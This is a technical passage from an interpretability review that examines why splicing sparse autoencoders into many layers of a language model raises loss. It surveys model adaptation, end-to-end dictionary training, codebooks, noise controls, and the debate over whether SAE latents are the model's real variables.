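Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders and nearly all the SAEs discussed so far were trained on the activations of an unmodified model. That training doesn't prepare a dictionary for inputs that other dictionaries have altered, or prepare the model to run on reconstructions. Researchers have tried changing the model, the dictionaries or both. Changing the model has produced the largest measured drops in joint loss, but it also creates a different model from the one the dictionaries were supposed to explain.

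### Adapting the model to frozen dictionaries

Chen and colleagues kept their SAEs fixed and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to run better on the SAEs' output. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in $W$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, so it needs few computing resources and can change the model only in limited ways.

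For a joint splice, the training runs with every SAE in place, so every layer learns on the altered activations it will receive. It minimises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted, spliced model. Because the target is the original model's predictions and not the next token, the adapted model gains little from learning new facts about the training text.

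Chen and colleagues trained on 15 million tokens. The last column below assumes that the unmodified model's loss is 2.0 nats, the low end of the plausible range. A higher base loss would raise every figure in that column.

| SAEs | Loss before adapting (nats) | Loss after adapting (nats) | Perplexity after adapting | Added loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 | 9 | 58% |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 | 12 | 71% |
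| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 | 19 | 88% |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 | 16 | 87% |

With seven SAEs, the model went from predicting about as well as a table of token frequencies to predicting text reasonably well. The SAEs were frozen, so they must always have been able to transmit enough information for decent predictions, at least once the layers around them had learned to use it.

The adapted losses also rise much more evenly than the original ones. Loss increases by 0.10 nats per extra SAE from one SAE to three, and by 0.08 from three to seven. The five-SAE model is about 0.3 nats above that trend, perhaps because of the particular layers used. The overall pattern looks additive, but it doesn't measure the interaction term, because each row is a separately adapted model and nobody has reported how much each SAE alone would raise the loss in the model adapted to seven.

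Much of the correction may happen right after the splice. In a single-splice experiment on a Gemma model, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layer following the SAE and got 88% of the improvement that came from adapting more of the model. They did not report this test for several SAEs, but if the same held for seven SAEs in Llama, adapting only seven of its 32 layers would give most of the improvement.

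### Whether an adapted model is still the one to explain

A circuit found in the adapted Llama explains how that model computes an answer, but the original may compute the same answer differently. Matching the original's predictions doesn't rule this out, because the objective compares only outputs.

The adapted model could also learn to use latents to carry information that their labels don't describe. It can't route information around an SAE on the residual stream, because everything from earlier layers has to pass through the SAE at each site, but it can change what the latents stand for. For example, the layers before an SAE could learn to faintly activate a latent for violent conflict whenever a name is about to recur. The layers after the SAE could learn to interpret the latent that way, while someone inspecting it would still call it a conflict feature.

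The sparsity limit leaves plenty of room for such a code. Choosing 50 latents out of 131,072 can convey about 636 bits per token, before counting the latents' values, while identifying one token in Llama's vocabulary takes 17 bits. Low-rank adapters may still not be flexible enough to learn an elaborate code.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes a cruder way for adapters to "cheat". An adapter placed before a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE can reduce the KL divergence by making more latents active, and training can't penalise the number of active latents directly because it isn't differentiable. The Llama SAEs don't have this problem because they use TopK. For other SAEs, a researcher could adapt only the layers after the splice, but in a joint splice nearly every layer comes before some SAE.

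Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes the model. They measured how far its activations moved, ran standard capability benchmarks, and used SAEBench, which tests how well latents match known concepts, among other things. They appear to have run all these checks with one SAE at a time. Adapting the model to seven SAEs meant compensating for much more damage, so it may have changed the model more.

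A direct check is to run the same text through the original model and the adapted joint splice, then compare the active latents at every site. If the conflict latent is active on the same tokens in both, it probably keeps its original meaning in the adapted model. Switching that latent off in each model and comparing the effects on the predictions would test whether later layers use it in the same way. Running the adapted model without the SAEs would show how far it had drifted from the original.

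### Training a dictionary against the model's predictions

The alternative is to leave the model's weights alone and train the SAE to preserve the model's behaviour. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) splices the SAE in during training and minimises the KL divergence from the original predictions, plus a sparsity penalty. This end-to-end objective has no term for reconstructing the SAE's input, so the SAE can discard any direction in the activation that never affects the predictions.

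A second version of the objective adds a penalty for changing the activations at later layers. For an SAE at layer $l$ of a model with $n$ layers, it is

$$\text{KL} + \phi\,\lVert f(x_l)\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{n-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{n-1} \lVert \tilde{x}_k - x_k\rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde{x}_k$ is the activation at layer $k$ with the SAE in place, and $\phi$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two penalties. The model's own layers still compute every $\tilde{x}_k$, and only the SAE's weights change.

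Braun and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 small. Three of their SAEs for layer 6 do similar amounts of damage:

| Training objective | L0 | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69 | 0.145 |
| Match the predictions | 28 | 0.144 |
| Match the predictions and later activations | 37 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both kinds of end-to-end SAE caused less than 45% of the loss increase that ordinary SAEs caused. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving ordinary SAEs more data or more latents barely helped.

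Karvonen found that most of the extra training time was unnecessary. He trained SAEs to reconstruct activations as usual, then switched to a combined objective for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big).$$

He reset $\alpha$ on every batch to make the two loss terms equal, because the reconstruction error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence. This short fine-tune removed 20% to 50% of the loss increase. On Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents, but it did worse at 20, where the SAE hadn't finished improving. Leaving out the reconstruction term gave about the same predictions but much worse reconstructions.

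Better predictions didn't make the latents better on every test. After ReLU SAEs were fine-tuned, a simple classifier could recognise concepts more accurately from a few latents, but switching latents off was less effective at removing a misleading association. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start had similar losses to the fine-tuned ones but scored noticeably lower on several such tests. Karvonen suggests that their latents might be closer to what the model computes but harder for people to interpret, though these tests can't show whether this is true.

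### A common error that is easy to correct

Karvonen fine-tuned the SAE, adapted the language model, and added a small trainable correction after the SAE. Each method reduced the loss increase, but combining them helped hardly more than using one. A rank-2 change to the SAE's weights gave over half the benefit of fine-tuning all of them. He concludes that SAEs trained only on reconstruction share a simple source of error that all these methods can fix.

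A simple error could matter much more in a joint splice than in a single one. Suppose ten SAEs all make errors with squared length $s^2$, and 30% of each squared error is a component that all ten share. The rest is uncorrelated. If the model's layers neither enlarge nor repair the errors, the total is

$$(100 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 0.7)\,s^2 = 37\,s^2.$$

Removing the shared component reduces each SAE's own squared error by 30% and the joint total by 81%, to $7s^2$. If the correctable errors at different layers are unrelated, removing them reduces the joint total by only 30%.

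Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to the truth. Doing so would take ten ordinary SAEs, ten fine-tuned ones, and a joint splice of each set. Karvonen expects lower KL divergence to help replacement models such as Anthropic's, but his experiments, like those of Braun and colleagues, use one SAE at a time.

### Why separate training leaves a gap

An end-to-end SAE learns to produce activations from which the original later layers can make the right predictions. In a joint splice, some of those layers receive another SAE's output instead, and that SAE may remove the information those predictions depend on.

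Suppose the SAE at layer 3 preserves information about a verb by writing it in a direction that ordinary activations hardly use. The model's later layers respond to that direction, so the predictions stay correct when only this SAE is spliced in. The SAE at layer 6 was trained on clean activations and has no latent for that direction, so it drops the information. The joint splice then fails, even though each SAE works well when spliced in alone.

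Braun and colleagues' measurements suggest that this risk is real. With an end-to-end SAE, the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, although the two SAEs had nearly the same loss. A later SAE would receive a less familiar input as a result. Braun and colleagues also report that end-to-end training with different random seeds doesn't reliably produce the same features. Lee and Heimersheim's sensitivity curves show that end-to-end SAEs have large errors that stay harmless only up to a certain size.

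Matching later activations addresses much of this, because the added penalty reduces the squared length of $\tilde{x}_k - x_k$, the error that reaches a later site. At later layers, SAEs trained this way had errors about the same size as an ordinary SAE's, but their single-splice loss was still much lower at equal L0. They seem the better candidates for a joint splice, although Braun and colleagues introduced the method to keep the model's computation close to the original, not to help later SAEs.

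Even so, the penalty covers only one SAE's error passing through otherwise unmodified layers. In a joint splice, the SAE at layer 6 has to encode activations that contain the combined error of all the earlier SAEs. It was not trained on such inputs, so it has not learned which latents to keep active when an error pushes some of them across their thresholds.

### Training on altered inputs

To prepare the later SAEs, one could splice in all the dictionaries during training. A natural objective for a set of sites $S$ would be

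$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q_S) + \sum_{k \in S} \beta_k\,\lVert \text{SAE}_k(\tilde{x}_k) - x_k\rVert^2,$$

with $q_S$ for the predictions of the spliced model. Each SAE reads the altered input but aims for the clean one. If its target were $\tilde{x}_k$ instead, a perfect SAE would pass on every earlier error.

Aiming for the clean activation helps most in directions where clean activations vary little. Suppose the clean activation has a variance of 1 along some direction, and an uncorrelated error adds a variance of 0.25. The best linear correction shrinks the noisy activation by a fifth and reduces the squared error only from 0.25 to 0.20. If the clean variance were 0.05, the best correction would reduce it to about 0.04. SAE errors seem to lie largely in directions where activations vary a lot, so correcting each direction separately may not help much. A nonlinear encoder that uses the whole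 vector could do better if other features contain information about what an earlier SAE lost.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one of the few works to describe an attempt at this kind of training, uses one SAE before an MLP and another after it. In the original setup, the MLP ran on the earlier SAE's reconstruction, and the later SAE learned from the MLP's output. Training was unstable because every change to the earlier SAE changed the data for the later one. At the start, the earlier SAE produced nothing meaningful, so the later one had nothing to learn from. The researchers switched to running the MLP on clean activations, which they also considered more faithful to the model.

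Both problems come from training the two SAEs at once from scratch. Training the SAEs in order, and freezing each before starting the next, would give every SAE a fixed set of inputs. Another option is to fine-tune finished SAEs together at a low learning rate, much as Karvonen does with a single SAE.

In a fixed chain, each SAE is trained on one particular combination of earlier splices, but researchers often want to splice SAEs into only some sites. The last of twelve SAEs could come after any of $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ combinations. Splicing in a random subset on each training batch would expose it to many of them. No published work seems to have tested any of these schemes with residual-stream SAEs in a frozen language model.

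Two recent designs link SAEs across layers while still training them on clean activations. Poduval and colleagues use their affine maps to make the input to a later SAE resemble its training data during a joint splice. On Pythia-1.4B, their residualized SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones (78% to 86%, against 82% to 90%), yet gave a lower joint loss with 160 or 320 active latents. Joint loss therefore depends on more than how well each SAE reconstructs clean activations.

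The same change had mixed effects on the latents. In Gemma-2-9B, simple classifiers that used five latents were 90.1% accurate with residualized SAEs and 86.5% accurate with ordinary ones. On Pythia, however, switching off residualized latents usually removed a misleading association less effectively than switching off ordinary ones. Poduval and colleagues note that residualizing changes only the training target, so researchers could combine it with other SAE objectives. One way would be to add a short KL fine-tune with all the SAEs in place.

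Fillingham and colleagues propose Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's SAE reuses all the encoder and decoder directions of the earlier layers and adds some of its own. Between 55% and 75% of the latents active at a layer came from earlier layers. Reusing directions might help in a joint splice, because a later SAE already has the directions in which an earlier one writes, but it might also reproduce earlier mistakes more faithfully. Fillingham and colleagues designed the SAEs to reduce the number of connections between latents and tested them only in pairs, so how splicing in many of them affects the loss is unknown.

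### Training the model to be easy to reconstruct

The compound loss increase got its name in an experiment that trained the model and its SAEs together. The researchers used a four-layer model with a 64-number residual stream that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. They attached an SAE before and after every layer, five in all, and trained everything on

$$L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i R_i.$$

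The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, $n$ is the number of SAEs, and $R_i$ combines the reconstruction loss and sparsity penalty of SAE $i$. They scaled the reconstruction loss by the length of the activation, because otherwise the model could have lowered that loss just by making its activations smaller.

This pushes the model towards activations that a few latents can describe. To check that the model itself had changed, the researchers discarded the SAEs from this training and trained new ones on the finished model. They did this for ten pairs of models, one regularized and one ordinary in each. The new SAEs usually did less damage in the regularized models at the same sparsity, although the results at layer 3 were less consistent.

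They then spliced in the SAEs at all layers and compared the compound loss increase with the total number of active latents. The regularized models again did better. The SAEs seem to have been trained on clean activations, so the improvement probably came from smaller errors at each site rather than from training on altered inputs.

The regularized models had slightly lower loss when predicting text, perhaps because the penalty reduced overfitting on such a small dataset. But a larger penalty can hurt performance, and training a large language model this way from the start would be expensive.

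A circuit found in the regularized model explains the model people would use, because there is no separately trained original that it has to match. The model could still have learned to pack several features into one latent, which would improve sparsity but make the latents harder to interpret. The researchers saw no sign of this in the features they examined, but they didn't report a systematic test.

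### A sparse bottleneck at every layer

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned language models to work with a sparse dictionary in every layer. Each dictionary, or codebook, is a list of learned vectors called codes. The model picks the $k$ codes with the highest cosine similarity to an activation and replaces the activation with their sum. Unlike a latent, a code is either on or off, so it can't convey extra information through small differences in value.

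The codebooks sit on the outputs of attention heads or MLPs, leaving the skip path intact. All of them are in place during training, and the objective combines the model's usual loss with a reconstruction loss for the codes. Selecting the top $k$ codes isn't differentiable, so gradients pass only to the selected codes.

They applied this to Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, using Wikipedia text:

| Codebooks on | Active codes in each | Loss (nats) |
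|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fine-tuned model) | | 2.41 |
| Attention heads | 8 | 2.74 |
| Attention heads | 64 | 2.55 |
| MLP outputs | 100 | 3.03 |
| MLP outputs, each split into 16 parts | 64 | 2.57 |

The attention versions have 16 heads in each of 24 layers, so 384 codebooks run at once. Eight codes chosen from 10,000 can convey only 91 bits, yet using all the codebooks together raised the loss by 0.33 nats with eight codes and 0.14 nats with 64. A model can therefore learn to work with many severe bottlenecks at once, at least when the residual stream bypasses them.

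Tamkin and colleagues ran the closest published test of joint dictionary training in a frozen model. They froze a 24-layer model and trained only the codebooks. Next-token accuracy was 28.4% when the codebooks were trained only to reconstruct activations, and 31.2% when they were trained on the model's usual loss. Training the model as well raised accuracy to 46.2%, not far below the 50.5% of the fine-tuned model without codebooks.

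Most of the benefit came from letting the model change. Part of the 15-point gain could be ordinary adaptation to Wikipedia text, if the frozen model hadn't already been adapted to it. The researchers also didn't tune each version's training settings exhaustively. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, codebooks trained on the usual loss did worse than ones trained only to reconstruct (47.1% against 51.7%), so the ranking isn't reliable. SAEs have graded values and might benefit more from joint training than codes do.

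The codes control the tuned models' outputs. In a four-layer model trained on sequences from a random state machine, replacing the MLP codes for one state with those for another shifted the predictions almost entirely to the new state. In the language models, activating codes for a topic steered the text towards that topic. These tests do not show that the original Pythia computes with the same features.

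Someone who deployed the codebook model itself wouldn't need to explain the original Pythia, but would be using a less accurate model. With eight codes per attention head, the 410-million-parameter codebook model had about the same loss as a fine-tuned 160-million-parameter Pythia without codebooks.

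## What a large joint loss does and does not show about the features

Researchers train dictionaries on a frozen model to describe how it computes. A joint splice tests that description by running the model on the dictionaries' reconstructions, and the model usually does badly. Researchers have disagreed about how much this counts against the latents since at least February 2024, when they discussed it in the comments on Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*.

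### The argument in the 2024 discussion

Bloom called his reconstruction scores "pretty good". One commenter recalled that 0.3 nats, about the most that any of his SAEs adds to the loss, is roughly the difference between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, which has almost seven times as many parameters. The commenter expected the errors to add up with all twelve SAEs in place, "possibly even worse than linearly", unless every SAE missed roughly the same information and the model didn't use that information to compute anything that the later SAEs capture.

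Further down, the commenter explained why the loss matters. If a model can't predict ordinary text well from an SAE's output, it is doubtful that the latents are the variables it computes with. Applied to a joint splice, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the latents are the variables the model computes with, the model should predict text about as well as before when it runs on the latents alone, whatever the text.
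2. Under a joint splice, it predicts text much worse.
3. So the latents are not those variables, or not all of them.

The argument is valid, and the results from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B support the claim about worse predictions, at least for ordinary residual-stream SAEs, but the opening premise is doubtful. A joint splice tests the decoder's directions, the encoder's values for them, and the assumption that an activation is the sum of those directions weighted by those values. A fault in any of these can ruin the predictions, so a bad result doesn't show that the directions are wrong.

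### Right variables, slightly wrong values

In the release, Bloom, a former computational biologist, compared SAEs to DNA sequencing. He wrote that you wouldn't be sure a sequencer was working unless it was reliable enough for you to put the DNA back into the bacteria. In the comments, he used the same comparison to make almost the opposite point, that he would expect even a fairly accurate measurement to cause a large error, because one or two wrong base pairs can kill the bacteria.

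The two lessons are compatible. If the bacteria die, you have no proof that the sequencer works, but it may still have read most of the genome correctly.

The comparison fits a language model only if the model is similarly fragile, but moderate errors in random directions barely change GPT-2 small's output. A nearly correct dictionary should therefore do little damage to such a model unless the dictionary's errors are large or in sensitive directions, and SAE errors seem to be both.

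Sequencing also has a standard remedy, which is to repeat the measurement. Suppose a machine randomly misreads one base in a thousand. It will make about 1,000 mistakes in a million bases, but a majority vote over three reads leaves only about three. Repetition doesn't help with a mistake that the machine makes every time.

Bloom suggested training many SAEs on the same model and showing that the results are very similar. Agreement would be reassuring, but SAEs that all miss the same thing would also agree. In a joint splice, averaging the outputs of five SAEs trained from different random seeds at every site could separate the error they share from the error that varies between them. If half of each SAE's squared error is independent of the other SAEs' errors, averaging leaves 60% of the total. The average uses up to five times as many latents, so the fair comparison is with a single SAE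 that has the same number active.

### A control for noise

A perfectly correct dictionary would also produce a compounding loss if random noise were added to its output. The recursion for accumulated error includes the sizes of the errors, their correlations and the gain of the layers, but no term for whether the latents are real. To interpret a joint loss, we therefore need to compare it with the same model's loss when equally large noise replaces each SAE's error.

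At each site, the experimenter would run the SAE on the arriving activation, measure the length of its reconstruction error, and add a random vector of that length to the activation. The noise removes nothing from the activation, so any increase in loss comes from imprecision. If $L(S)$ is the loss with SAEs at every site in $S$ and $L_{\text{noise}}(S)$ is the loss with noise at those sites instead, the relevant quantity is $L(S) - L_{\text{noise}}(S)$.

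The result of a noise control will depend on the noise's direction. For single splices, Gurnee found a large gap between the damage done by SAE errors and by random ones, but most of it seems to disappear when the noise has the covariance of real activations. Even that noise is distributed differently from SAE errors. A stricter control would take the SAE's error on an unrelated token, rescale it and add it to the current token's activation. If this did as much damage as the current token's own error, imprecision would be enough to explain the loss. If the token's own error did more, the SAE would probably be dropping something that mattered for that token.

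Nobody seems to have published either control for a joint splice. The single-splice results suggest that realistic noise would account for a good part of the joint loss. That would weaken the case against the latents, but it wouldn't explain why a correct dictionary makes such large errors. An SAE is deterministic, so its errors must come from features it hasn't learned, latents it activates incorrectly, or structure that a short sum of directions can't express.

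### What the errors contain

These explanations predict different remedies:

| Possible cause | What should reduce the error |
|---|---|
| Features the SAE hasn't learned | A larger dictionary |
| Right directions, wrong latents or values chosen | A better encoder for the same dictionary |
| Structure that isn't a sum of a few directions | Neither, at the same sparsity |

The best evidence comes from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, which attributes the linearly predictable part of the error to features the SAE hasn't learned. The rest, the nonlinear error, is harder to explain.

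The paper tests whether a better encoder would help by using gradient pursuit, which keeps the dictionary fixed and searches for better latent values while the SAE is running. This reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly, so bad encoding is probably not the main cause, although a step-by-step search can miss the best combination of latents.

A linear transformation of an earlier layer's SAE outputs removed more of the nonlinear error. Some of that error must then be information that the earlier dictionary already had in usable form, so it can't all be noise or all be impossible for a dictionary to capture. The rest is still unexplained.

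According to the paper, the nonlinear part of the error also causes a share of the loss increase in proportion to its size. As a rough illustration, suppose that the errors of Bloom's twelve SAEs divide in the proportions the paper found, with 15% to 72% linearly predictable, and that the loss increases from each site add up. Eliminating the linearly predictable error at every site would lower the predicted increase from 1.67 nats to between 0.5 and 1.4. Learning the missing features would therefore help, but even at the low end, perplexity would be about 60% higher than the original model's.

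### A fault that the loss can miss

Latents can also be misleading without much effect on the loss. In *All of Joseph Bloom's Comments + Replies*, Bloom describes an experiment in which Gemma-2-2B had to identify the first letter of a word. He and his collaborators compared SAE latents with probes, which are classifiers trained directly on activations. They looked for a set of 26 latents that causally controlled the answer but couldn't find one.

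This problem is called feature absorption. A latent that seems to mean "starts with S" may stay off for a particular word because the latent for that word already supplies its first-letter information. The sum of the latents' contributions is still correct, so later layers get the right input and the loss needn't rise. But anyone reading the latents would conclude that the word doesn't start with S. Bloom calls this "measurement error in the SAE method" and expects it to affect more than spelling.

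Bloom's collected comments also cover OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. It is an unusually good test case because researchers already know that it represents the state of each square on the board. In the experiment discussed there, the SAEs had latents that classified some squares but missed those in the middle ring. Andy Arditi reported very similar results from the original OthelloGPT model. The experiment's author pointed out that SAEs can find many interpretable latents and still miss the variables a person would look for.

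The author hadn't measured how well the model played with an SAE in place. Someone could measure this with SAEs at every layer, and also with dictionaries built from the known board directions plus whatever else is needed to reconstruct the activations. The second experiment would test the argument's opening premise by showing whether the model still plays well when dictionaries with the right variables are spliced into many layers at once.

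### Whether explaining a narrow task is enough

In the thread under Bloom's release, another researcher replied that the loss on all text matters only if the goal is to replace the whole model. Someone who wants to explain a narrow task, monitor a model or detect lies does not need a full replacement.

The reply is largely right about monitoring. A monitor reads the activation without changing the forward pass, so every SAE gets a clean input and errors can't compound. Absorption is a more serious problem there, because the monitor misses a warning if a latent stays off when it should fire.

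Explanations are harder to defend this way, because one can easily be fitted to a narrow set of text. The commenter gave the extreme case of a single token, where each layer's activation is one fixed vector that you can call the feature. This explanation is nonsense, even though it reconstructs every activation perfectly and needs only a very simple linear map from each layer's feature to the next.

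The same trick works on more than one token, because a TopK SAE with one active latent can store one activation per latent and reproduce each exactly. With 24,576 latents, the size of Bloom's SAEs, it could store the activations from 192 passages of 128 tokens. Splicing such an SAE into every layer would give a compound loss increase of zero on those passages. The circuit diagram would also be simple, with each latent leading to exactly one latent in the next layer, but it would be useless for any other passage.

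Testing on new prompts reveals a lookup table like this, so the researcher who defended narrow explanations pointed to work on how GPT-2 small decides which of two names should complete a sentence. The explanation in that work held up fairly well on prompts designed to break it. But it is in terms of attention heads, so it doesn't show that explanations built from SAE latents generalise equally well.

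A small experiment in the thread shows that a narrow test can be too easy. A researcher kept only the $k$ strongest latents in a reconstruction and checked which name an attention head attended to. When the prompt contained Mary and John, three latents were enough for the head to attend to Mary, as it did in the original model. When Martha replaced John, the head needed more latents. A reconstruction from a few latents may be enough to distinguish two very different names but not two similar ones.

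Part of the dispute is about whether language models rely mainly on general algorithms or on many simple heuristics. The commenter argued that a network has a finite description length, so it must reuse general algorithms across many tasks. On this view, if researchers need a different set of features for every task, and the sets don't fit together, they have probably missed those algorithms. The other researcher thought it plausible that even the most capable models mostly combine a huge number of simple heuristics, in which case separate narrow explanations could all be true. Neither had decisive evidence, as the other researcher acknowledged.

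Still, the latents alone are not always enough, even for very narrow tasks. For example, removing the residual-stream error terms also badly disrupted the choice between singular and plural verbs.

### Variables that don't add up to the activation

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq identifies a less obvious weakness in the opening premise, arguing that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary. He imagines a model with a thousand animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", in a 50-dimensional part of its activations, where the dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, and others respond to anything large, including houses and economies. The model therefore computes with both the animal directions and the attribute directions.

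Each set describes the same part of the activation completely:

$$a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i(x)\,f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j(x)\,f'_j.$$

Here $f_i$ are the animal directions, $f'_j$ are the attribute directions, and $c_i$ and $c'_j$ are their values. A dictionary that included all 1,050 variables at their true values would output $2a(x)$. Its error would be as long as $a(x)$ itself, and splicing it in would probably do great damage even though every latent was correct.

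Ordinary training wouldn't produce that dictionary, because the squared error would be enormous. It would more likely learn the animals, since representing an elephant takes one active latent that way and about 50 with attributes. The reconstruction would then be perfect in this part of the activation, and the joint loss would be no higher than before, even though the dictionary would miss the attributes, which are half of the explanation in Bushnaq's example. A circuit that reads only size would seem to have a thousand separate connections, one to each animal.

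One commenter objected that the animals are just combinations of attributes that often occur together, so the attributes are the true units. Bushnaq answered that circuits still read the elephant direction specifically, and a diagram drawn only with attributes would make those circuits almost impossible to recognise. His example is hypothetical, and he is guessing that such cases are common in real models.

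Bushnaq is nevertheless one of the stronger critics of the losses that SAEs cause. He estimates that most single splices reduce a model to the level of one trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, or worse. He also thinks the loss can understate how much an SAE misses. One that captured only 10% of the features might raise the loss by a fraction of a nat, because a model can get many common tokens right with few of its features.

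### Error terms as an answer

Circuit researchers can reasonably add error terms, because these keep the model working and let researchers measure how much the latents leave unexplained, as the completeness score does for Anthropic's graphs. Even an SAE with a large error may adequately explain a particular behaviour if the error has little effect on that behaviour.

Error terms come with no explanation of what they represent. With all twelve of Bloom's SAEs in place, about 505 latents in total are active per token, while the twelve error terms add 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per token. Those numbers are mostly small, but matching the original model exactly requires them.

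A circuit that includes error terms can't, as a whole, predict what the original model will do on a new prompt, because researchers have to run the model on that prompt to get the error terms. The circuit's latents and connections might still generalise.

The recorded error terms can also contain part of the answer, as swapping them in Gemma-2-2B showed. A circuit that gives the right verb only with error terms from the same prompt is therefore missing part of the reason for the choice. A useful check would be to replace the error terms with those from other prompts that have the same task but different answers. If the behaviour survives this swap on new prompts, the latents probably account for it.

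### Recent evidence on each side

Three results from 2025 and 2026 make it harder to blame the joint loss entirely on wrong latents. Karvonen (2025) removed part of the loss with a rank-2 change to an SAE's weights. This change leaves most of the dictionary nearly intact, so that part of the loss is poor evidence that the directions were wrong. Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted a Llama model to frozen SAEs, and it predicts text reasonably well from them, though perhaps not by using the latents as the original model would. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured a special sensitivity to latent directions in Gemma-2-9B. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain if the latents have nothing to do with the model's own variables.

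Other recent work supports the sceptics. Udell tried and failed to link separately trained SAEs in GPT-2 small, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) concluded that some of what transcoders learn doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Bolik and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of a noun's latents when the noun follows an adjective, which is odd if those latents are stable variables for what the noun means.

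Researchers can also use SAEs like a clustering algorithm, to find patterns worth investigating, without claiming that the latents are the variables the model computes with. A large joint loss is not an objection to this use. But without that claim, the case for tracing circuits from one latent to the next is much weaker, because a path through useful patterns may not be the one the model's computation follows.
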